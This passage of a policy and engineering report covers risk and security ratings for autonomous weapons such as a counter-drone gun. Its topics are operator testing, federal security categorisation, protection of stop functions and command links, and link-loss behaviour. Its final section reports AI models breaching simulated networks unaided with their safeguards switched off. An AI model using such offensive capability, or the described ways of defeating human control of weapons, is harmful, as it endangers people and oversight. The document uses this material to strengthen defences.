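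The base could prevent this by letting the operator refuse shots but not start them. The operator could then only reduce the number of wrongful shots, but could not fire at a real attacker that the software missed. Which design is better depends on how often the software misses drones and whether the base has another defence.

These are strong reasons not to assume that human oversight makes a weapon safer. They don't show that autonomy is safer, which would need test results too. If a defence must act too fast for human approval, its owner should say so and rate it as autonomous, instead of adding an approval button for an operator who has no time to think before pressing it.

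### What to demand before lowering a rating

The main evidence should be a measured catch rate for seeded errors, which are wrong proposals that testers mix into the operators' ordinary work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this test for AI agents that need human approval, with any test action blocked before it takes effect. On the gun, testers would disconnect the firing circuit, so a mistaken "Yes" is recorded but harmless. The guidance also calls for data on how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse or edit a proposal. If approvals are a formality, it treats the system as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

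As with the car industry's test drivers, operators must catch 29 seeded errors without a miss to show a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If they miss one, the test needs 46 seeded errors. Testers should spread these over many operators, because one skilled operator's results are weak evidence of how the others would perform.

Seeded errors can make operators seem better at catching mistakes than they are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that people may detect seeded errors more easily than natural ones, and that people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Testers can reduce the first problem by replaying mistakes that the classifier really made, with the original radar and camera data. Fixing the second takes longer, because errors must appear in the test as rarely as they do in real use. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, a test with 29 errors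 requires 1,450 proposals, or about nine hours at 22 seconds each. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it requires 29,000 proposals and about 177 hours.

A base might reasonably skip the longer test, but it should then run shorter tests with errors at several frequencies. If the catch rate drops from 95% to 80% as errors become rarer, the assessor has no grounds for assuming a catch rate of 90% in service, where errors are expected to be rarer still.

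The workload also has to be realistic, with night shifts, radio chatter, bad weather and several drones at once. The assessor should ask for separate results from the busiest conditions in which the owner will let the gun fire, because an average over a quiet month could hide a catch rate close to zero during an attack. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with a system less as they tire, and rotating them between tasks. It also advises against giving oversight to anybody who benefits from an approval, so the base shouldn't judge its operators by the number of drones they shoot down.

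Testers should record wrongful refusals as well as the errors that operators catch. An operator who refuses everything catches every error but is useless for defense, and commanders will soon replace that operator or remove the approval step.

The most important test of human supervision covers the whole stop function, from the moment the wrong target appears on the screen until the gun can no longer fire. The error has to come unannounced, because an operator who presses the stop button on the tester's signal is only checking the wiring. The slow attempts matter more than the average. Suppose the gun fires four seconds after displaying its target. If operators need three seconds on average to stop it but take more than four in one attempt out of five, the stop function fails 20% of the time.

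*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* distinguishes the time a person taking over the controls needs to acknowledge the alert from the time they need to gain competent control. The Uber operator looked up about a second before the crash, too late to do anything useful. Testers should also repeat the stop test with a failed screen and a slow or jammed link.

The assessor can then base the rating on the lowest catch rate consistent with the test results, in the worst conditions the owner allows. If the operators missed three of 29 seeded errors, they caught 90%, but their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. The owner can run a larger test, restrict the gun to quieter conditions, or accept the rating the gun would have with nobody at the console.

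## Turning the rating into security requirements

A safety rating determines how much analysis and testing a lethal system needs, but it doesn't specify a single password, lock or encrypted link. Security engineers choose those in a separate process, which starts from the information a system handles. For American government systems it has six steps:

1. List the information and commands that the system handles.
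2. Rate the harm if each one leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable.
3. Look up the control baseline, the starting list of security measures for that result.
4. Tailor the list to the system.
5. Record every departure from the list in the security plan.
6. Ask an official to authorise the system.

Security engineers call each protective measure a "control". Password rules and fences are controls in this sense, but an operator's power to refuse a shot usually isn't.

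### Rating the information and commands

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) distinguishes three kinds of loss. Information loses confidentiality when unauthorized people see it, integrity when somebody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability when people or machines can't get it in time. An assessor rates the potential impact of each kind of loss as low, moderate or high.

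Under FIPS 199, harm to people is a high impact if it involves loss of life or serious life-threatening injuries, and a moderate impact if it is significant but falls short of that. So if tampering or an outage could cause a hazard that MIL-STD-882E rates Catastrophic because someone could die, the impact is high. A hazard rated Catastrophic only because it could destroy $10 million of equipment needs a separate judgement, since FIPS 199 refers to "major financial loss" without giving a figure.

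FIPS 199 illustrates the method with a power plant that supplies a large military base. The plant's sensor readings need no confidentiality, but their integrity and availability are both rated high. Its routine office information is rated low for all three properties. The system takes the higher of the two ratings for each property, so it is rated low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because details of how the system works would be useful to an attacker.

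For the counter-drone gun with human approval, a short version of the list might look like this:

| Information or command | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks and camera picture | Moderate | High | High |
| Operator's approval | Low | High | High |
| Stop command | Low | High | High |
| Map of sectors where the gun must not fire | Moderate | High | High |
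| Maintenance log | Low | Moderate | Low |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **High** |

An assessor can easily leave the stop command out of the security requirements because it is a few bytes long and contains no secrets. To avoid this, the assessor can go through the hazard list and ask, for each death, which message would have to be false or missing for it to happen.

If an approval to fire is missing, the gun holds its fire, so a passing light aircraft is safe. The approval still has a high availability rating, because people on the base could die in a drone attack that the gun failed to stop. The severity rating can leave those deaths out, but the FIPS 199 rating must include them, along with damage to the organisation's ability to do its job.

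### From a category to a list of measures

Civilian agencies reduce the three ratings to one by taking the highest. They then use the matching baseline from NIST's catalogue of security measures:

| Overall impact | Measures in the baseline, including enhancements |
|---|---|
| Low | 149 |
| Moderate | 287 |
| High | 370 |

A single high rating is enough to require all 370 security controls. Nearly every civilian system that could kill someone if tampered with therefore gets the same list of controls, much as all lethal hazards share one severity category.

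The armed forces use a different rule. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security policy for military and intelligence systems, keeps the three ratings separate in its instruction CNSSI 1253. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, each with its own list. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) states that all the Department's systems must follow this instruction, whether or not they count as national security systems.

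Keeping the three ratings separate is better for autonomous systems, because a change in the operator's role may affect only one of them, and the civilian rule would often hide that change.

The baselines have to suit payroll databases as well as guns, so they can omit measures that a weapon needs. Only the high baseline requires components to fail in a known state, which for the gun might mean holding fire. NIST's catalogue includes a requirement that two people approve a dangerous command, but none of the three baselines includes it, so an owner who wants it has to add it.

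### Tailoring the list and recording the changes

Tailoring means removing measures that don't fit, replacing them with equivalents, setting details such as time limits, and adding what the baseline lacks. It is necessary because a measure that works well in an office can be dangerous on a weapon. The Department of Defense lists limits on unsuccessful logins among its priorities for AI systems in operation. Locking a laptop after three wrong passwords hinders thieves, but the same rule on the gun operator's console could let a saboteur lock the operator out. The base might instead put the console in a guarded room and let the operator stop the gun without logging in.

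The owner has to record that deviation in the security plan. If it leaves a risk unaddressed, the owner must also enter it in a "plan of action and milestones", a list of known weaknesses that the owner must track until they're fixed. The Department of Defense warns that tailoring doesn't entitle anyone to accept unmanageable risks or skip steps.

A useful entry gives the reason for the change and what replaces the missing measure, as in "Login lockout removed because it could block the stop command; two guards control access to the room." A hurried reviewer would accept "Login lockout: not applicable," but the fuller entry lets the next reviewer check details such as whether there are still two guards.

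Plans can also count measures that somebody else provides, which engineers call inheritance. For example, the gun might inherit a firewall from the base's network. The assessor should confirm that the firewall sits between the gun and likely intruders, because a technician's laptop plugged straight into the mount would bypass it.

In the last step, authorisation, an authorising official reads the evidence and can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Under the Pentagon's AI guide, the hardware and software that host an AI model need this authorisation, but the model doesn't need its own. Engineers assess the model's security separately and add the results to the host system's file.

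Under the guide, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. An official could therefore approve the gun's security without knowing how often its classifier is wrong or how many of those errors operators catch. The file should include both figures, because they show how much damage an intruder could do by disabling the operator's check.

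### Where the degree of autonomy drops out

The Pentagon published the AI guide in July 2024 and revised it a year later. It covers every AI system that the Pentagon uses or operates, from office software to weapons. The Pentagon says a system's exact category depends on its "mission function, mission impact, and information processed, stored, or transmitted".

Autonomy is not on that list, and the guide doesn't use it anywhere else in the categorisation. The glossary defines it as the ability to accomplish goals independently or with minimal supervision, but no step of the procedure uses the definition. The guide refers to Directive 3000.09 several times as a companion document, mostly in connection with weapons, testing plans and the decision about when a model should stop learning.

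Two identical guns with the same targets and the same data would therefore get the same security category even if one needed approval for every shot and the other needed none. The guide comes closest to separating them in its advice on tailoring, which tells officials to consider "the actions being performed by the AI system". An official could take this to include how independently the system acts, but doesn't have to.

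The Directive requires cybersecurity to match the consequences of a failure, but it has no method for converting a degree of human control into a security rating. Covering autonomy in the Directive and security in the guide is arguably sensible, but without such a method, an official could follow both documents faithfully and never consider whether the fully autonomous gun needs stronger protection.

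The guide's tables also have a column of security measures for the AI model and one for the infrastructure that hosts it, but none for the people who oversee the system. One listed threat is an attacker who floods the AI with junk data, or "chaff", to influence its output. If the gun needs human approval, the same flood also burdens the operator. Sixty false tracks in a minute would leave the operator one second to review each, even if the classifier labelled every one correctly.

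Both columns also include an emergency shutoff. In NIST's catalogue, this is a protected switch that cuts power to equipment, such as the machines in a data centre. A base could meet the requirement by installing one in a server room, without giving the gun's operator any way to stop the gun.

The guide describes itself as guidance and best practice, so assessors do not have to follow a particular list. Each organisation also sets its own tolerance for risk. Assessors can therefore add autonomy, but they can also carelessly ignore it.

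### Adding autonomy to the security category

To rate integrity, the assessor should assume that an attacker has falsified one item of information, then check whether a person could still prevent the death using evidence the attacker has not altered.

Suppose the gun's software only marks a drone on a screen, and a soldier aims through plain sights. A false mark can't kill the people in a light aircraft unless the soldier also mistakes the aircraft for a drone. An assessor could defend a moderate integrity rating for the mark if tests showed that soldiers reliably ignore false marks. If the soldier aims using the screen, the mark and the screen's picture both need a high integrity rating.

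If the gun is fully autonomous, no person is there to notice a wrong target, so everything that can change its choice of target needs a high integrity rating. That includes the radar feed, the map, the settings and the classifier's training data. More autonomy therefore usually raises the integrity rating. If the whole system is already rated high, more autonomy increases the number of items that need that protection.

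The catch rate from the operator tests can't simply carry over to this judgement, because an intruder may control what the operators see.

How high to rate the availability of the link between a machine and its operator depends on what the machine does when the link fails. A driverless shuttle, for example, might ask a remote operator for help when it encounters something it can't interpret. If the shuttle can pull over and wait, losing the link is mostly an inconvenience and the rating might be moderate, but if it might stop on a level crossing, the rating needs to be high. Losing the link is even more dangerous with a gun under human supervision, because the gun keeps firing and the operator can no longer stop it.

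A machine that depends on a human link therefore usually needs a higher availability rating for that link. A fully autonomous gun works without an operator's link, so the link could get a low availability rating in the most dangerous configuration. That low rating is reasonable, because protecting a link that nobody uses would be pointless. But averaging the three ratings, or citing the low one as evidence that the gun is safer, would be a serious mistake.

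CNSSI 1253 has no field for any of this, but an assessor can add three entries to the security plan: the configuration the owner has authorised, the last point at which a person can prevent a death, and all the information that person relies on at that point. An authorising official who reads these entries will know which links and screens the safety rating depends on, though protecting them is a separate engineering problem.

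### Rating the attacker as well as the loss

FIPS 199 rates how bad a loss would be, but not who might cause it or how hard it would be to cause. A gun in a locked compound and a gun connected to the public internet can get the same category. Several other schemes cover these factors.

The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) grew out of a problem that the Pentagon's testing office reported in 2015. The office kept finding the same high-risk vulnerabilities in almost every system it tested. Programmes had complied with the security rules well enough to get authorised, but their requirements documents contained no binding targets for withstanding an attack. By the time testing exposed the vulnerabilities, fixing the weapons could mean expensive redesign.

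The Joint Staff's method is to rate a planned weapon on four factors: its type of mission, the capability of its likely attackers (in five tiers), how much it depends on computers and connections to other systems, and the impact of losing or compromising it. Together, these factors determine the weapon's cyber survivability risk category. The category shapes the performance targets that the Pentagon writes into the weapon's requirements, such as keeping critical functions running during an attack.

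Autonomy fits under the third factor. A rifle with iron sights doesn't depend on a computer, while a fully autonomous gun can't operate without one. The 2022 edition added an explanation of how a need for AI or unmanned systems could help determine the level of dependency early on. That addition comes closer to covering autonomy than the AI guide does. However, dependency is not quite the same as autonomy, because a gun that needs human approval to fire may use as many computers as one that acts alone, and more links.

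The Joint Staff had used the scheme to review more than 340 requirements documents by 2022, but deliberately didn't prescribe how to measure the result. In August 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to dismantle the Pentagon's main process for approving new requirements, the only process in which the scheme was mandatory. A programme can still use the method voluntarily, and the order doesn't weaken the argument for putting security targets in the contract.

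Factories and power plants use IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems. Its security levels describe the attacker that a system should resist:

- Level 1: somebody who causes a breach casually or by accident.
- Level 2: a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills.
- Level 3: an attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems.
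- Level 4: an attacker like that with extensive resources and strong motivation.

A weapon that a hostile state might attack needs level 4 security, at least for the parts that can make it fire or prevent operators from stopping it. Engineers divide a plant into zones, connected by channels called conduits, and give each its own target level. At the air base, the firing and stop circuits could form one small zone at level 4, and the maintenance records could sit in another at level 2. Dividing the system this way is much cheaper than protecting everything equally, and a small zone is easier to examine.

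The standard also distinguishes between the level an owner wants, the level a product can provide and the level an installation has achieved. A controller truthfully sold as "level 3" might end up in an installation that achieves only level 1 because nobody changed the default password. An assessor should therefore ask which level the installation has achieved.

Car makers rate individual attack paths under the standard ISO/SAE 21434. They describe a damaging event, such as a false steering command at motorway speed, and rate its effects on safety, finances, operations and privacy. They then rate the feasibility of each attack path, considering factors such as the time, expertise and equipment needed. An attack through the car's mobile connection usually gets a higher risk value than one that requires an hour with a cable under the dashboard, even though both would cause the same crash.

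Feasibility ratings go out of date quickly, because a newly published tool could let a beginner do in an afternoon what now takes an expert a month. They also make it easy to underestimate what attackers know. For a lethal system, low feasibility is a good reason to delay fixing an attack path, but not to leave it open permanently.

Of the three, the car industry's method adds the most to a rating that relies on human control, because tracing attack paths can reveal where a single attack would defeat both the human check and the software. If the classifier and the operator's screen both receive data through one network switch, an intruder who takes over the switch can deceive both. Neither a FIPS 199 category nor an IEC 62443 level would necessarily show this. The most practical combination for the gun is to take the list of measures from CNSSI 1253 and use attack paths to decide which matter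 most.

### Which of the new rules exist yet

American policy in this area has been changing since 2025, though much of the change consists of orders to write documents. On 24 September 2025 the Pentagon, which had begun calling itself the Department of War that month, announced that the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct would replace its existing risk management framework (Department of War, 2025). The department criticised the old framework for static checklists and manual processes that ignored operational needs and cyber survivability. The new one has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and relies on automation and continuous monitoring.

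The diagnosis is fair, and it matches what the Joint Staff had written three years earlier. A weapon whose software changes every month needs more than an occasional inspection. But the announcement mentions neither degrees of autonomy nor a new way to categorise systems. Automated monitoring can also only track what people have configured it to track, so a dashboard could show every server as healthy while the operator approves targets without looking at them.

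The old rules also appear to remain in force. In July 2026 the Department of War's policy library still listed DoDI 8510.01, the instruction for the old framework, along with the AI guide, but no document for the new construct. A policy chart that CSIAC updated in November 2025 includes DoDI 8510.01, CNSSI 1253 and FIPS 199. It also lists CNSSP-28, a separate CNSS policy on the cybersecurity of unmanned national security systems, which anyone assessing an armed drone should consult.

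Congress added its own instructions in the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises one of them in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). That section gave the secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to produce a cybersecurity policy for AI, and required a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August.

Section 1513 concerns AI that the Pentagon buys. It calls for a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices", as quoted in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). In *CMMC for AI*, the lawyer Matthew Ferraro compares this framework to CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. CMMC is itself unsettled, since the Pentagon's library in July 2026 included a memo on suspending its second phase.

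According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors these requirements. For a gun, that calculation should include the benefit of better security to the people beyond the fence, even though the programme office would pay for it.

Lawfare says AI cybersecurity is one safety-related area where Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree. Both also want speed. AFCEA, an association for defence communications, reports that the same act requires an "expedited review process" for products that need authorisation. A quicker review does no harm if the evidence is ready, but it makes a missing assessment of autonomy easier to overlook.

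NIST is developing more specific guidance in the form of overlays, which are ready-made sets of adjustments to a baseline for one kind of system. It proposed a series of overlays for AI in an August 2025 concept paper (NIST, 2025). The one closest to the gun's classifier covers "predictive" AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. NIST circulated an annotated outline of it in January 2026 and asked for early comments by 13 February (NIST, 2026). At that point the project had published no overlay. An assessor should check for a later draft, but should still expect to add requirements for the human role, because these overlays concern the security of the AI.

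President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, the same three properties as in FIPS 199. It also calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The gun's security plan would therefore need to cover a supplier's remote update channel, since a new classifier could arrive through it overnight.

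| Document | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | No public version apparent |
| Report to Congress (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | No public version apparent |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems (NSPM-11) | 3 September 2026 | No public version apparent |
| Classified annex (NSPM-11) | 3 September 2026 | Would not be public |
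| Joint risk strategy with baseline AI security practices (NSPM-11) | 3 October 2026 | No public version apparent |
| Standard methods for testing AI (NSPM-11) | 3 October 2026 | No public version apparent |

Officials may have met these deadlines without announcing it. The joint strategy and the testing methods go to White House officials for review before publication, and some of the testing methods may be classified. In October the NSA (2026), NIST and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing incidents that involve advanced AI, but it isn't clear that this was one of the documents the memorandum required.

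The bodies that write the rules are changing too. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential policy re-established the CNSS and made the NSA's director the national manager for national security systems. A new edition of CNSSI 1253 would be the obvious place to add a question about human control, because every Pentagon system must follow it.

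Older weapons are also a problem. Bernstein (2026) reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* on 3 December that defence leaders were working to secure legacy hardware against cyber threats. An owner who adds a learned classifier to a 20-year-old gun mount may find that the mount's control computer can't encrypt its commands or check who sent them. If nobody can replace that computer, the owner has to record the weakness in the security plan and may have to keep the gun less autonomous than its new software would allow.

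## Protecting the means of human control against attack

A gun that requires human approval to fire deserves its better risk rating only if the operator sees an accurate picture and the gun responds only to the operator's answer. If an attacker can falsify the picture or imitate the answer, the gun is at least as dangerous as one with no operator, but its recorded rating doesn't change.

An average error rate can hide the danger of an attack on the operator's screen. Suppose an operator misses 10% of the software's errors on a normal day and all of them when an attacker controls the screen. If the attacker controls it 1% of the time, the average miss rate is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 100% = 10.9%, only slightly above the normal rate. But the attacker chooses which 1%, and might choose the hour when a transport aircraft is landing. The security plan therefore has to protect everything the operator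 depends on.

### Sensors and displays

Sheh and colleagues point out that drones carry receivers for satellite positioning and for the signals that other aircraft broadcast to show where they are. An attacker is unlikely to get into an organisation's network through these receivers, but false position signals could make a drone attach the wrong location to everything it records. A false position would shift the counter-drone gun's map of sectors where it must not fire. Because the gun stays in one place, engineers can survey its position once and leave out the satellite receiver. A vehicle's plan should require checking its position against sources that don't use radio, such as landmarks on camera.

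Aircraft broadcasts could also warn the operator that a supposed drone is a Cessna. The operator shouldn't rely on them alone, though, because some light aircraft don't transmit and a hostile drone could imitate one that does.

A frozen picture can mislead an operator as badly as a false one. The plan should require the screen to show how old the picture is, and to go blank when the data stop. The operator's own camera needs a separate cable, power supply and screen, so that an intruder in the classifier's computer can't control both views. Testers can test these protections by falsifying the output of one component at a time and seeing whether operators notice.

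The screen should also show the sensors' condition, because the pilot of a self-stabilizing drone may have to take over suddenly when its position data fail. Sheh and colleagues caution that warnings help only if the pilot has attention to spare for them.

### Commands and the stop function

Encryption hides a message, while authentication lets the receiver check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it. An approval to fire needs authentication more than secrecy, because an enemy who can forge an approval can do far more damage than one who can only read it. Each approval should name one target, expire quickly and work only once, so that nobody can reuse it.

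A command to stop the gun should require less proof of who sent it than an approval to fire. The base can prepare for a false stop by having a second defence, but a false approval could kill the people in a passing aircraft. The gun could stop when anyone presses a button inside the guarded area, and restart only when an authorised person allows it.

The stop function shouldn't pass through the main computer, which an intruder may control. A better design is a separate circuit that must carry current for the gun to fire. Pressing the stop button, cutting the wire or losing power stops the current, so the gun can't fire. But this lets a saboteur disarm the gun by cutting the wire, so the cable needs physical protection.

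An assessor can check whether the stop function is independent by listing everything that the firing path and the stop path share, such as a power supply, a network switch or a technician's password. An attacker who compromises any shared item may be able to both fire the gun and block the stop command.

Cutting power to a drone in flight would drop it on whoever is below, so its independent stop might instead be a second receiver that locks the warhead and leaves the flight controls running.

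The Department of Defense gives little attention to protecting the means of human control in its AI cybersecurity guide. It says that confidentiality and integrity are often the primary objectives for AI systems, and that availability matters because troops need timely information. A team that followed this guidance could carefully protect the classifier's secrets and still send the stop command over an ordinary office network.

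### Keeping the machine in its authorised mode

An assistance-only gun is safest from an attacker trying to change its mode if no wire connects its computer to the trigger. If the same mount has to support several modes, the next best barrier is a key switch on the gun that software can't override. A menu setting is much weaker, since anyone who obtains the administrator's password could change it from another country.

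Some weapons have no lock to prevent full autonomy. According to Just Security, armed forces keep certain weapons below full autonomy "by doctrine and policy alone". Those rules would not restrain an intruder, so when rating the risk of deliberate attack, an assessor should treat such a weapon as fully autonomous until its owner adds a lock.

Anybody on duty should be able to switch the gun to a less autonomous mode without the key, but switching to a more autonomous mode should require the key and perhaps a second person. A lamp wired directly to the switch should show the mode, because an intruder who changes the mode might also change what the screen displays. A commander under attack may resent the delay in switching to a more autonomous mode, but can reduce it by keeping the key with the duty officer and practising the change.

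### Updates, suppliers and records

A digital signature on an update lets the gun check that the file came from the supplier and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the update is safe, because the supplier could sign a bad classifier in good faith, or an intruder in the supplier's offices could get a malicious file signed. The plan should therefore require the owner to test the update on a gun that can't fire and then add a second signature. It should also prevent anyone from reinstalling an old version with known weaknesses.

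Other computers in the gun may need this protection as well as the main one. Sheh and colleagues write that a drone can have separate computers for vision, motors, battery and radios, each with software that an update or an attacker could change. An organisation's ordinary security tools usually can't manage these computers. If the organisation's policy forbids unmanaged devices, staff may buy the drone anyway and ignore the risk. Sheh and colleagues recommend changing the policy to allow such devices openly, with other protections.

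Sheh and colleagues warn that even the vendor may not be fully aware of the AI inside a product, and that updates which promise to "adapt behavior or optimize performance" often contain some. An update could therefore make a machine more autonomous without anyone describing it that way. The plan should list every component and its source, and require suppliers to report break-ins and changes in their products' behaviour. Inspecting samples won't reliably find a hidden function that activates only in rare conditions, so engineers should also limit each component to the connections it needs. A battery controller, for example, doesn't need to send messages to the firing circuit.

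Records matter most after something goes wrong, as the ship's recordings did in the Vincennes case. For the gun, the plan should require a record of the raw sensor data, the picture sent to the operator, the operator's answer, the mode and the software version. The gun should send each entry at once to a separate store where its crew and suppliers can't edit or delete it. Engineers can also link entries mathematically, so that if someone later changes one, it no longer matches the next. These measures can't correct data that was false when recorded, so the raw data from several sensors are worth keeping.

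### What the machine does when the link fails

The owner has to decide in advance what the machine will do if it loses contact with its operator. The table shows four options for an armed drone that normally needs human approval. The criticality index comes from MIL-STD-882E, where 1 is the most critical. The table assumes that the index was originally 2 because of the human check.

| Behaviour after link loss | Control over the weapon | Effect on the rating |
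|---|---|---|
| Stop: lock the weapon and land | It can't attack without a person | Weapon software stays at 2, but landing software that could kill someone needs its own rating |
| Return: lock the weapon and fly home | It can't attack without a person | Weapon software stays at 2, but flight software may be at 1 because nobody can correct it |
| Continue: finish the approved attack | A person chose the target but can't call off the attack | Software moves to 1 |
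| Act alone: look for new targets | Nobody chooses or can intervene | Software moves to 1, and the drone becomes an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 |

The last two options have the same index, although they differ greatly. A drone that continues can hit the wrong thing if the scene has changed, and one that acts alone can also choose the wrong thing. An assessor should record the directive's category next to the index to show this difference.

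The risk of letting a drone continue its attack after its link fails depends on how much time is left before impact. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 largely piloted the munition themselves and had to give up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security. If the link fails two seconds before impact, the operator loses little chance to change the outcome, but if it fails five minutes earlier, the approval may be out of date by the time the drone strikes. The plan could let the drone continue only if the link fails within, say, the last five seconds before impact, and otherwise make it break off.

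Returning is riskier than it seems because the drone needs accurate position data, which the attacker who jammed its link may also be falsifying. Its route home could also cross a town. Stopping is usually the best choice for the gun because it is already on the ground, but this lets an enemy switch it off with a jammer or wire cutters.

A gun supervised by an operator is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review because of that supervision, which ends when the link fails. If the gun would then act alone, its owner should either make it hold fire after link loss or seek approval for the fully autonomous configuration.

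The gun also has to detect the failure in time. Suppose the console sends a short signal every half second, and the gun treats the link as lost after five seconds of silence. If the link fails just as a target appears, and the gun fires four seconds later, it will fire before it detects the failure, when nobody can stop it. A one-second limit would prevent that, but the gun would then hold fire during brief interruptions too. A protected cable reduces both problems.

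### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming gives both sides a strong reason to let drones make more decisions on board, because a drone that stops whenever it loses its signal is of little use near a jammer. Just Security describes two weapons that handle jamming differently.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups by hand. The drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact. This mostly matches the third option in the table. It would meet the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon if the drones ranked only targets within a specific group that an operator had chosen. The method also suits parked aircraft, because an approval stays valid much longer for them than for tanks that can scatter.

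The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is a drone that searches for a target and then dives into it. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. If so, it takes the fourth option and is fully autonomous. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how people see Russian weapons. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, the drone's capabilities don't establish how its crews have used it.

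Armies want drones to make decisions onboard because of jamming, but a designer can let a drone keep flying towards the target its operator chose without letting it choose another. Some drones in the war instead trail an optical fibre, which keeps the operator connected despite radio jamming but limits where the drone can fly. If an army still decides that it needs a weapon like the V2U, that weapon should be rated as fully autonomous, even if the army has a good reason for using it.

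### Whether removing the link makes a weapon more secure

Removing a weapon's command link prevents an enemy from jamming the link or sending false orders through it, so defenders of autonomy can argue that removal improves security. But an attacker can still interfere with the weapon's sensors, training data, updates or supplied components, and without the link nobody can stop the weapon afterwards.

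The trade-off depends on how likely each route is. Assume that an attack through the link always defeats the operator, and that an operator would stop some of the harm from other attacks:

harmful attacks with a link = link attacks + other attacks × share the operator fails to stop

harmful attacks without a link = other attacks

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1% through the link and 2% by other routes, and that an operator using the link would stop 60% of the harm from attacks by other routes. With the link, the rate of harmful attacks is 1% + 2% × 0.4 = 1.8% a year. Without it, the rate is 2%, so removing the link slightly raises the risk. If link attacks were twice as likely, the rate with the link would be 2.8%, and removing it would lower the risk.

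This calculation favours removing the link because it leaves out accidents. An operator also catches some of the software's ordinary mistakes, which are probably far more common than successful attacks. Removing the link gives up that protection, and may mean that nobody learns of a break-in until the weapon has done something wrong.

A less drastic change is to remove the commands an attacker would most like to send. The gun could have a receiver that accepts only a "stop" command, with no way to approve a target, change the mode or install software. An intruder who took over that link could disarm the gun but couldn't make it fire.

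### The threat in late 2026

Attacks that once needed a skilled team are becoming easier to carry out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April.

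AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test, Zero Energy, which used a company network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

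Thesis9 also reports the limits of the result: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A base with alert defenders would be harder to attack. But a weapon's network that nobody monitors at night is closer to the test conditions, and a hostile state may have models without such safeguards.

Industrial control systems, which operate physical machinery, are closer to a gun mount than a company network is. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's cyber range for such systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.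 Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to the Zero Energy result (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). For a lethal system, the first entries to revisit are those where an attack was rated unlikely because it would take experts weeks. The owner can also have a capable AI model attack a copy of the gun's network, with the weapon disconnected, before an enemy attacks the real one.

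The second change concerns cryptography, the mathematics behind encrypted links and digital signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away.

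Three days earlier, American agencies had said that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told those responsible for the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" the change and to remove several unapproved encryption methods. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In their later statement, the companies confirmed real weaknesses but didn't name the algorithms or explain how far an attack could go, so the gun's owner can't tell from it whether the gun's link is affected.

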